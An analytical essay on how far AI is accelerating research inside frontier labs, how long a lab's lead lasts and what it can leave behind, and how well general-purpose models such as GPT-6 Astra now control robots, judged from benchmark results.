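Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes one way to track how much of a lab's AI research and development AI does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude rate how automated each was. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task meant doing most of it from broad instructions while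 a person supervised. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own.

The 26% figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster research goes. If Claude did that share instantly and nothing else changed, the work would take 74% as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the true speedup could be higher.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively credits AI assistance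 with about 80% of the acceleration. In the example above, a leader moving at 1.9 times its old speed would be 17 months ahead after a year, compared with 11 months at 1.4 times.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which is slight evidence that it still expects rivals to gain from hints. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses METR's finding that there is no clear bottleneck to further acceleration.

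In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counted 3.1 workdays of agent activity for every human workday in the company's research organization. It predicted that overall progress would not keep pace with agent activity, because people would spend more of their time on tasks that agents do badly and compute would limit the number of experiments.

OpenAI's November figures show that the agents' performance is uneven. Between March and October, their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so better models may not explain all of the rise. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

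Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own development. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that the lab had seen no significant speed-up and that people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

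At least one lab has probably sped up noticeably, but there is no sign yet that followers' lag, measured in months, is growing. By Raschka's dates, Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier when its weights came out than Kimi K3 had been. Followers also have coding agents, including some made by the leading labs.

Parker Whitfill, who studies the economics of AI, has used this last point to question whether AI-driven research would lock in a lead. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. Once GPT-8 is on sale, a follower can use it to build GPT-9 without paying for the earlier steps. Whitfill asks how OpenAI could stop this, legally or technically.

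One reply is that OpenAI may not release GPT-8. It could keep the model for its own researchers and sell a weaker general model, a very capable but narrow one, or only the products that GPT-8 makes. It could also limit how much outsiders use GPT-8. But these measures would fail if someone stole the weights.

Even with equal access to the leader's agents, a follower would pay more, because it would be charged list prices for what the leader gets at cost. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. For 100 researchers working 250 days a year, that comes to $60 million a year, which a well-funded follower could afford. In *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, Mink points to both early access and large budgets as sources of advantage. Early access looks more important, since a follower can raise money but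 can't buy a model before it goes on sale. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it.

### A checklist for a given field

Nobody has a formula that gives the catch-up time for a new field. A reasonable estimate comes from working through these steps:

1. Decide what the follower has to match. If customers stop caring above some level, use that level. If they always want more, or if only first place pays, use the leader's current level and allow for its further progress.
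2. Find out when outsiders first learned that it could be done, and start the clock there. To get the leader's full head start, add the time it had the capability in private.
3. Check whether followers can query the leader's system. If they can, start from the five to eight months it took open models to match the first reasoning and agent models. If they can see only a finished product, start from AlphaFold 2, where seven months produced something clearly worse.
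4. Look at what the leader has published and who has left it. A full paper can remove most of the guesswork at once.
5. Compare the two sides' compute. If the follower has a tenth as much, expect copying to close only part of the gap unless it wants a single narrow skill.
6. List the data that the follower would have to collect for itself, and divide the amount by the rate at which it can collect it. A robot maker that needs a million hours of operation, and has 1,000 robots working 2,000 hours a year each, needs six months.
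7. Multiply the length of one test by the number of rounds the follower will probably need. A program can check code in minutes, but a laboratory experiment may take weeks.
8. Ask whether AI is speeding up the leader's work in this field, and whether the follower can buy tools that are just as good. If it can't, use the formula above to lengthen the estimate.
9. Add together the steps that have to happen one after another, and count only the longest of those that can happen at the same time. Give the result as a range, and compare it with a past case from the same field if there is one.

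## Working out whether a temporary lead leaves something lasting

After estimating how long a lead will last, the next step is to estimate *A*, the value of what the lab still holds when the lead ends. The model that produced the lead will probably be a small part of that value. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks the weekly sales of 358 model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. The typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Newer models from rival firms took four-fifths of the lost share.

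A frontier version's share halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but didn't decline in translation. The market grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year, so revenue from the median version still on sale was only 8% lower than at the start. What a developer carries over from one version to the next lasts longer, losing 39% to 50% of its value a year by the paper's estimates. That is slow for AI but fast compared with a patent.

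In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) uses similar evidence to argue that governments shouldn't drop safety rules to win a lasting lead. On the LM Arena leaderboard, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The leaderboard is based on votes on chat answers, so this doesn't show that the American lead had almost gone. Abiri accepts that even a short lead could be worth dropping the rules for if it delivered something decisive before it ended. A lab in robotics or science takes a similar risk when it spends its own money to gain a short lead.

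A few months' lead could leave a lab with lower costs, ownership of discoveries, or a head start in self-reinforcing growth. The three small models below show how each would work. Their numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not forecasts.

### Lower costs from producing first

Suppose two firms build the same robot. Each doubles its output every six months, so the total it has ever made doubles every six months too. Each doubling of that total cuts the cost of a unit by 20%. Economists call this regular fall a learning curve, and as a formula it is

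unit cost = *c* × *Q*^(−0.32),

where *Q* is the number of robots the firm has made so far and *c* is the cost of the first one.

A leader that starts six months earlier stays one doubling ahead, so its robots always cost 20% less. When the follower's cost has fallen from $100,000 to $80,000, the leader's is $64,000. After ten doublings, the follower's cost is about $10,700 and the leader's is $8,600. The leader's robots would still cost 20% less even if the two firms' AI had been equally good since the sixth month. The leader could also use its lower cost to undercut the follower, win more of the sales and learn even faster.

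The gap depends on how much output grows in the six months. If output doubled only every two years, the leader would be a quarter of a doubling ahead and its robots would be about 5% cheaper. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) reports that the most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years. At that pace, a six-month lead would make the leader's robots less than 2% cheaper.

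The cost gap also shrinks if growth stops. Suppose the leader's output levels off, and the follower's levels off at the same rate of production six months later. Two years after that, the leader's costs are about 5% lower, and after five years less than 3% lower. The gap shrinks because the leader's early lead becomes a smaller share of all the robots it has made.

Spillovers, meaning knowledge that rivals get without paying its full cost, can close the gap even during rapid growth. Firms can take a rival's robot apart, hire its engineers or buy from the same suppliers. If the leader has produced 2 units in total and the follower 1, and each learns half as much from a rival's robot as from its own, the leader has the equivalent of 2.5 units of experience and the follower has 2. That cuts the cost gap from 20% to 7%. If the follower learns from the leader but the leader doesn't learn from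 the follower, both have 2 and the gap disappears.

A follower with enough money can also build faster. If its output doubles every five months instead of six, it catches up 30 months after it starts.

The 20% figure is a reasonable middle value. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. The estimates range from one to ten doublings in chemicals and from one to two and a half in hardware. The estimate for the whole economy is three, which means costs fall by about 20% per doubling. They found no data they trusted for robots. A leader one doubling ahead would have 50% lower costs if halving them took one doubling, but only 7% lower if it took ten.

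### Taking discoveries from a limited pool

Now suppose there is a fixed set of discoveries, and whoever makes each one first owns it. The leader has the same chance, λ, of making any remaining discovery in a given month. If an equally able follower arrives *L* months later, the leader can expect to own this share of the set already:

1 − e^(−λ*L*).

With λ = 0.1, that is 45% for a six-month lead and 26% for a three-month lead. From then on the two compete as equals and split the rest, so a lab with a six-month lead ends up with about 73%. Its share of the value could be higher, because a sensible lab pursues the most valuable discoveries first.

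The result is very sensitive to λ. If each discovery has a 1% chance per month, a six-month lead secures only 6% of them. Most problems that stay hard even with the new model will still be unsolved when the follower catches up, so the most promising targets for a short lead are problems that the new model makes easy and that nobody could solve without it.

The rate must also account for every step needed to secure ownership. If a set contains 1,000 possible discoveries but the lab can run the necessary experiments on only ten a month, it will secure at most 60 in six months, however good its model is. The lab must also be able to own the result, which is possible for a new molecule but not for a theorem. If better models keep opening up new discoveries, 45% of today's set may be a small part of what people eventually find, and the lab would need to be ahead again for the next set.

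The relevant *L* may be longer than the measured lead if the lab moves its computing power from training new models to making discoveries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that stops improving altogether. While the gap is wide, the follower has a lot to copy and moves quickly. As the gap narrows, there is less to copy, and the follower increasingly has to do its own research. If *G* is the gap when the leader stops, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and copying closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, the follower catches up after

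(1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) months.

The paper takes a catch-up time of roughly 12 months from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a measured lead of six months, this implies that copying initially accounts for 80% of the follower's progress. In the pool model, raising *L* from 6 to 12 would increase the leader's early share from 45% to 70%. But the 12-month figure is an assumption, and a lab that stopped improving its models would also give up the coding revenue that depends on having the best model.

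### Growth that speeds up

In the third model, output after *t* months is 1/(24 − *t*) for the leader and 1/(30 − *t*) for the follower, so the follower reaches each level of output six months after the leader. The growth rate rises with output, so the leader grows faster. Its output is 1.25 times the follower's at the start, 1.5 times at month 12 and 4 times at month 22. With steady exponential growth, the same six-month delay would give a constant ratio.

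*The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, an essay about poor countries that adopt AI late, compares this to the Tour de France. When riders reach a descent, the distance between them grows even if they pedal equally hard, because the rider in front reaches the slope and speeds up first.

This kind of growth is one route to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether a country could gain this advantage through economic growth alone. Today a country can't readily turn extra output into extra workers. If AI and robots did all the work, it could use extra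 output to build more of them, which would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up, and the largest economy would increase its lead over the others.

One objection to a lasting lead is that countries that trade grow together, so a country with a quarter of world output couldn't outgrow a bloc of all the others unless it first reached more than half. Forethought thinks AI could take the United States past that point, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) makes a similar comparison with the first countries to industrialise.

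No country makes everything it needs, and leaving world trade would be expensive. Forethought answers that if leaving cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what remained. It also considers whether members of a winning bloc would fear being outgrown next. If 51 people can outgrow the other 49, 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the other 25. A shared ideology or a single government might keep the bloc from splitting this way.

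Forethought finds one objection most convincing, which is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers would be outside the leading country, and its AI companies would compete to sell to them. A German manufacturer, for example, could use American AI to build new robots in Germany. To outgrow the world, the leading country would have to block many profitable sales like this one. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI did the research, because no people would know the secrets. The commenter thought a head start of years would definitely be enough, and one of months "maybe". This answers the concern about spying, but customers could still take apart the robots they buy and copy them.

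Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a lab acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and then had nine months before rivals matched its AI. To pass the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns, it would need nine doublings, or one a month. If its capital doubled once a year, it would have about $1.7 trillion by then. The author bets against monthly doubling soon after AI reaches human level, though according to a later note it is more plausible if AI research has already sped up dramatically.

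The one-year figure comes from Davidson and Hadshar's work on what they call an industrial explosion, which they divide into three stages. AI first directs human workers, perhaps raising physical output tenfold. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, very small machines take over much of the construction. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively put the first doubling time for self-replicating robots at around a year, and expect the robot population to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

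The physicist Damon Binder also arrived at roughly annual doubling. In an interview with Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder explains how he used tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate growth if labour were free. A reader who reposted the interview objected that the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The same objection applies to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate.

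The formula in the third model can't hold for long, because the leader's output becomes infinite at month 24. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such a curve would require rounds of improvement, such as training a model that then helps to train the next, to become arbitrarily short. If the rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on, infinitely many fit into four years. But if every round takes at least, say, a month, only a finite number fit into any period, and output stays finite no matter how large each improvement is. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the length of a round could approach zero.

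Growth can still speed up for a long time without becoming infinite, and Ord agrees that self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. But a limit on speed does limit what the lead is worth. Suppose growth accelerates until output doubles every *d* months and then holds steady, with the follower still six months behind on the same path. The ratio between them settles at

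2^(6/*d*).

Over six months, output grows by a factor of 1.4 if it doubles once a year, 4 if it doubles every three months, and 64 if it doubles every month. So at the speed Davidson and Hadshar expect at first, a six-month lead is useful but hardly decisive.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, warns that diminishing returns, limited computing power and the growing resources needed to check improvements could all slow growth. Ord also expects growth to level off eventually, according to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473*. A follower on the same path would then catch up, and the ratio would return to 1. To stay ahead, the leader would need to use its lead to acquire something others couldn't take back. Forethought's example is solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches Earth. For a lab, it might be patents or the best factory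 sites.

### When feedback outweighs copying

A lab's lead could also compound without any intelligence explosion. Robots in use collect data, the data improves the control model, and a better model sells more robots. The economist Tobias Sytsma has worked out when a loop like this is strong enough. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two competing economies, but the reasoning also fits two firms. Let *x* be the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and *z* its advantage in how much AI it has in use. Once the initial head start is over, and if hardware is plentiful,

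growth of *x* = −*m*·*x* + β·*z*

growth of *z* = ρ·*x* − *n*·*z*.

Copying and catch-up close the two gaps at rates *m* and *n*, while β, the effect of wider use on quality, and ρ, the effect of better quality on use, widen them. The lead grows if β × ρ is greater than *m* × *n* and disappears over time if it is smaller. Suppose each gap would close at 20% a year without these effects, so *m* × *n* is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, but if both are 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead disappears.

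Sytsma ran thousands of simulations of a fuller model that includes hardware and investment. The two economies converged in about a fifth of the runs, whether the head start was 3 months or 24. A longer head start mainly made the divergence more extreme. With fast investment, it raised the share of runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years from 46% to 62%.

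Those percentages aren't probabilities, because they depend on the range of assumptions Sytsma chose. Some 96% of the extreme runs involved AI progress that fed on itself, and under the chosen range five-eighths of all runs would have that property. The model also assumes that copying doesn't get faster as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if it did, runaway gaps would become less common and stay finite. The more useful result is that whether a lead grows depends on the strength of the feedback, while the length of the head start mostly affects the size of the lead. A lab hoping to benefit from robot data should therefore find out early how much each extra robot-hour improves its model, and how much of that improvement rivals can copy.

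### Who owns what the invention needs

The models so far assume that the leader keeps whatever its lead produces. David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) explains why inventors often don't. If rivals can easily copy an invention but the complementary assets it needs are scarce, the owners of those assets tend to take most of the profit.

One of Teece's examples is EMI's CT scanner. Hospitals needed training, support and servicing for such a complicated machine, and EMI was poorly prepared to provide them. General Electric, which already had the experience and the customers, overtook EMI.

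Some complementary assets, such as delivery trucks, are generic. Many suppliers can provide them on ordinary terms, so a lab doesn't need to own them. Others are specialised, such as a network of hospitals able to test treatments for a rare disease. A lab should try to buy, build or contract for specialised assets while it is still ahead, because its bargaining position gets worse as soon as the owner can invite a second lab to bid. If the second lab is only one to three months behind, negotiating an acquisition or a factory lease can easily take longer than the lead lasts.

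The same problem could arise between countries. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether authoritarian states could come to dominate industry even if they lose the race to build human-level AI.

*First-Mover Advantages* (1988), by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, lists three ways a company can benefit from being early. A pioneer can stay ahead in technology through experience or patents, take scarce assets before anyone else, or win customers who then find it hard to switch. The first two correspond roughly to the learning-curve and discovery-pool models. The paper also lists advantages of coming second. A follower can copy the pioneer's research, wait to see which product customers want, and adopt a newer technology while the pioneer is still tied to the old one. In robotics, a lab that built factories for one design could be stuck with them when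 a better design appeared.

Switching costs matter even for labs that only sell model access. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a customer that adapts an AI developer's model for its own product and learns to do so more cheaply with experience. That experience gives the customer a reason to stay when a rival developer enters. A developer may therefore charge little at first so that the customer gains more experience. In the formula *pT* + *A*, this lowers *p* to raise *A*.

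This strategy works less well if the customer can reuse what it has learned with another model. A robot maker's recordings and safety tests would probably be useful with any control model, but its knowledge of one model's particular mistakes would not. Most of the benefit may also go to the customer rather than the lab, because the customer employs the people who are skilled at using the model. *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (2026) argues that once AI tools are widely available, firms differ mainly in how well their employees use them.

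### How long users take

A lead can also run out before many people have used the better technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because organisations have to change how they work and, where mistakes are dangerous, gain confidence that a system is safe. Factories were similarly slow to benefit from electric motors because they had to redesign their layouts around them.

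Smartphones spread quickly by historical standards, but Sytsma cites figures showing that their use still took four years to rise from 10% to 50%. If a new kind of robot followed a standard S-shaped curve at that speed, only about 3% of potential customers would adopt it in the six months after the first 10% did. The remaining 87% or so would still be choosing when the follower arrived.

Rapid progress can make customers wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait for better models. Better future models make AI more valuable, but they also give the firm more reason to delay commitments it can't reverse. The paper calls this the "AI waiting paradox". A pilot lets the firm learn while it waits, so a leading lab may win many pilots but few permanent customers.

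In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project answered Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption by arguing that people were already taking up AI quickly, including in jobs where mistakes matter. That is good evidence about chatbots, which anyone can try in a minute, but much weaker evidence about machines that a factory has to buy, install and certify.

A lab could also avoid the delay by keeping its best models in-house and using them for its own work, as in Abramovitch's plan. Only its own staff would then need to adopt the technology, although experiments and construction would still take time. Slow adoption is therefore a more serious problem for a lab that sells robots than for one that searches for molecules.

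The last reply is that the follower has to wait for customers too. But a lab that is first to win 3% of the market gains little if the other 97% choose freely later. Its lead can survive slow adoption only if the first few customers are worth much more to it than their share of the market. They could be, because they might provide nearly all the data anyone has from real use, and if that data improves the product enough, it helps the lab win the remaining customers.

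### When a lead persists and when it fades

| What to check | The lead tends to persist if | The lead tends to fade if |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in production | Output doubles about as fast as the lead is long, or faster | Output grows slowly or levels off |
| Learning from production | Knowledge stays inside the firm | Rivals learn from the product, staff or suppliers, or build faster |
| Supply of discoveries | The new model makes valuable discoveries easy, and the lab can own them | Testing capacity limits the lab, nobody can own the results, or new opportunities keep appearing |
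| Feedback from use | Data and revenue from use improve the product faster than rivals copy it | Copying is faster, or extra data adds little |
| Speeding-up growth | Output comes to double within weeks or a few months, and the lab acquires assets it can keep | Doubling still takes a year or more, or growth levels off before the lab owns anything scarce |
| Complementary assets | The lab owns them or has secured them by contract | Other firms own them and can choose between labs |
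| Customers' experience | It is useful only with the lab's own model | It carries over to a rival's model |
| Speed of adoption | The lab is its own main user, or early users commit and supply valuable data | Most customers wait or run pilots until rivals have caught up |

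## Testing whether better general-purpose models control robots better

A lead in general-purpose models helps a lab in robotics only if better general-purpose models are also better at controlling robots. Until summer 2026, there was little evidence that they were. Language models could plan what a robot should do, but specialised models had to move it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra outscored the specialised models on several benchmarks, although the testers hadn't trained it for any of the tasks.

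### From listing steps to moving the gripper

In April 2022, Google researchers released SayCan, a system in which a language model broke a job into small steps. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, gives the example of cleaning up a spill, where the steps would include getting a rag and going to the spill. The model's knowledge of the world let it choose a rag over a placemat. But it couldn't produce movements, so other software had to turn "pick up a rag" into the motion of an arm, which turned out to be the harder problem.

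The next year, Google researchers took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model, or VLA. It took in an instruction and a camera image and output a series of numbers for the gripper's position and rotation. RT-2 worked fairly well in new situations, but it was slow. The largest and most capable version needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second.

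Physical Intelligence's π0 was the best robot-control model of October 2024. It joins a vision-language model to a separate component that generates movements by flow matching, which refines random numbers into a smooth sequence of movements. The model has 3.3 billion parameters, which makes it small enough to run on modest hardware. Its successors include π0.5 and a family called world action models, which also predict what the cameras will see next.

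Specialised models like these can be quick and precise, but they do badly when the instruction takes some thought. On the simulated benchmark RoboDojo, π0.5 completed about 15% of tasks that need a long series of actions, but under 2% of open-ended ones.

General-purpose models had the opposite weakness. In 2024, researchers got GPT-4 to specify gripper positions directly, but they needed separate software to find the objects. This July, Anthropic tested a range of general-purpose models on several robot bodies. Newer models were improving: Claude Opus 4 scored 0.115 on Anthropic's combined measure, and the much newer Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.389. But none could control a humanoid robot without help from a specialised model, and they completed at most 5.5% of the tasks in LIBERO-40, a standard set of simulated tasks.

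### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough early test, which used RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot. The research group includes members of the RoboDojo team. At each turn, Astra received three camera images and the current position of both arms, but no depth measurements, and replied with a target position for one arm or both. Ordinary software with no learned skills then planned a path to the target. Astra had up to 100 turns per attempt.

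Over 2,100 attempts, 50 for each task, Astra succeeded 22.48% of the time. The best of the 40 specialised models on the public leaderboard, DM0.5, succeeded 19.34% of the time. GPT-5.5 used the same controls as Astra and succeeded only 0.88% of the time, so the set-up alone can't explain Astra's result.

Astra's average hides very uneven performance. The table gives success rates by type of task for Astra and the two highest-ranked specialised models.

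| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA (G0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.00% | 2.08% | 1.58% |
| Generalisation | 30.50% | 10.95% | 12.83% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% | 7.33% |
| Long series of actions | 8.25% | 19.50% | 32.25% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% | 20.42% |

On a task that involved solving an equation, Astra succeeded in 40% of attempts and no specialised model succeeded. On a tower-building task, G0.5 succeeded in 78.7% of attempts and Astra in 2%. In one attempt, Astra knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block.

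The comparison wasn't entirely even, because Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring, which the specialised models hadn't received. However, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that the usual limits on the number of steps can make Astra look much worse than it is.

Astra did worse when it was shown how to do a task. In 340 attempts in each condition, it succeeded 22.9% of the time without a demonstration, 17.9% with one demonstration in images, and 12.9% with one in text. One possible reason is that Astra already understood the tasks and was failing at the movements. Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real hardware, but stopped because it kept commanding unsafe movements, some of which damaged the equipment.

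Astra's first place on RoboDojo lasted three weeks at most. By 24 September, Simate, a three-month-old start-up, was claiming the top spot for a specialised model, according to 智东西's *让AI研发下一代机器人！成立三个月登顶物理AI评测榜单，押注Physical RSI* (2026). In October, 雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆* reported that a system from Manifold AI had scored 46.58, counting partial credit, compared with Astra's 28.97. A month later, DoNews's *从“刷分”打到“补缝”，机器人新竞赛升温* (2026) reported a success rate of 64.9% for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 27.6% for its predecessor. These systems may have had different set-ups, so the exact margins don't mean much.

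Results also vary a lot between benchmarks. On NVIDIA's RoboLab, which has 120 simulated tasks, Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time when it controlled the robot directly and 74.8% when it worked through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, according to 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026). NVIDIA's leaderboard gives π0 a 5.0% success rate on the same benchmark.

### Newer models on real arms and a humanoid

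The robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a pair of real robot arms. Its benchmark, Ember-0, has 16 tasks, and each model attempts each task 30 times. People label dropped objects and collisions. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026) reports that the average success rate rose from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra (September) to 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra (November). GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

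This is probably the best evidence that newer general-purpose models control real robots better, because the tasks and hardware stayed the same.

Artificial Analysis previewed a test on physical robot arms in October, then a test on a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, in November. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten household and light industrial tasks. A model practises each task five times and keeps only the notes and code it has written. It then starts afresh in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and task details. Each attempt earns 100 points for full success and fewer for partial progress.

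GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 71.0 points, compared with 57.5 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 53.7 for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. It fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack. No model finished an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

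The best model can now easily work out the right melody and press the keys, but it can't easily put away a plate, which is a problem for anyone hoping to sell household robots soon.

### How fast the best models are improving

Most robot benchmarks cover a fixed set of models and their creators don't update them, so it is hard to follow progress across them. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* says that robotics still lacks an equivalent of the chatbot arena. Playground, a company that ranks robot-control models, tries to solve this by combining benchmarks into its Robot Intelligence Index. The company also offers to evaluate developers' models, so it benefits commercially if people pay attention to the ranking.

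The index uses ratings much like those in chess. If one model is *D* points ahead of another, its odds of outscoring the other on the same benchmark are

10^(*D*/400) to 1.

A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the higher-rated model. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), π0 has about 1,250 points and GPT-6.2 Astra has 2,051, so the odds are roughly 100 to 1 in favour of GPT-6.2 Astra. As of 23 November, language models ranked first and second, ahead of every specialised model. Nine of the top ten models had come out in the previous three months.

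The best model's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks. Progress has also sped up on other measures. On the five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in three months. On precision tasks, there was no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, but the best model's odds have since risen 21-fold.

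Suppose two labs improve at the same rate and one is three months ahead. At the old pace, the leader's odds against any common rival would be 2^(3/5), or about 1.5, times the follower's, and the leader would outscore the follower about 60% of the time. At the new pace, the odds double 2.6 times in 13 weeks, so the leader's odds would be 2^2.6, or about 6, times the follower's, and the leader would outscore the follower about 86% of the time.

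The five-week figure is shaky, however, because it comes from less than three months of uneven progress. From early September until early November, every new leader had odds of around 20 to 1 of beating π0. Then Claude Fable 5.2 reached 50 to 1, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 104 to 1 eight days later. A trend measured in late October would have shown that progress had almost stopped. Progress was also unusually slow in the year before September, when the odds rose just 2.4-fold, so some of the recent jump may be catching up with the longer trend.

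A three-month lead is also hypothetical. Claude Fable 5.2 lost first place to another frontier lab after eight days. On a different test, RoboColiseum, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% and GPT-6 Astra 75.99%, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. The top labs seem very close in robotics, as on the general indexes.

### Why better odds needn't be worth money

Playground's odds compare one model's score with another's, so a model that completes 2% of tasks beats one that completes 1%, even though neither succeeds often enough to sell. Commercial value depends more on how often the robot succeeds. SemiAnalysis argues that a robot must first prove reliable, and then do enough work to justify its cost.

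Suppose the sixfold gain carried over to a robot's odds of completing a task, which it might not. A robot that succeeds 40% of the time would then succeed 80% of the time, and one that succeeds 95% of the time would reach about 99%. The first robot would still need someone standing next to it because it would fail one time in five, while the second might no longer need that person. A large gain in the ratings could therefore add almost nothing to *p*, the extra monthly profit from being ahead in the formula *pT* + *A*, until the robot is reliable enough for a particular job.

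### Whether general skill explains the jump

General-purpose models often control robots by writing code, so models that code better should also control robots better. Playground compared 21 language models on its own index of robot control and on 13 coding benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On this evidence, a lab that improves its model's coding will usually improve its robot control too, even if that isn't the lab's aim.

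The newest leading models do much better than their coding scores predict. Playground fitted a trend to the 13 models released before October and found GPT-6.2 Astra 382 points above it. That is nine times the odds that its coding skill alone would suggest, or about 16 months of progress at the old pace. Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above the trend. Also controlling for general ability, as measured by Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, hardly changes either figure.

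Within the same lab, a larger gain in coding did not always come with a larger gain in robot control. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating was 317 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, though its average percentile on the coding benchmarks was only seven points higher, at 86. From Google's Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is close to the trend.

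Playground believes labs have started training their models specifically for robots, but it accepts its public data can't show the cause. The explanation is plausible for OpenAI, which rebuilt its humanoid robot laboratory in early 2025 and has collected a lot of data there, according to 未尽研究. It would also fit the gains in precision, where general-purpose models had been weakest.

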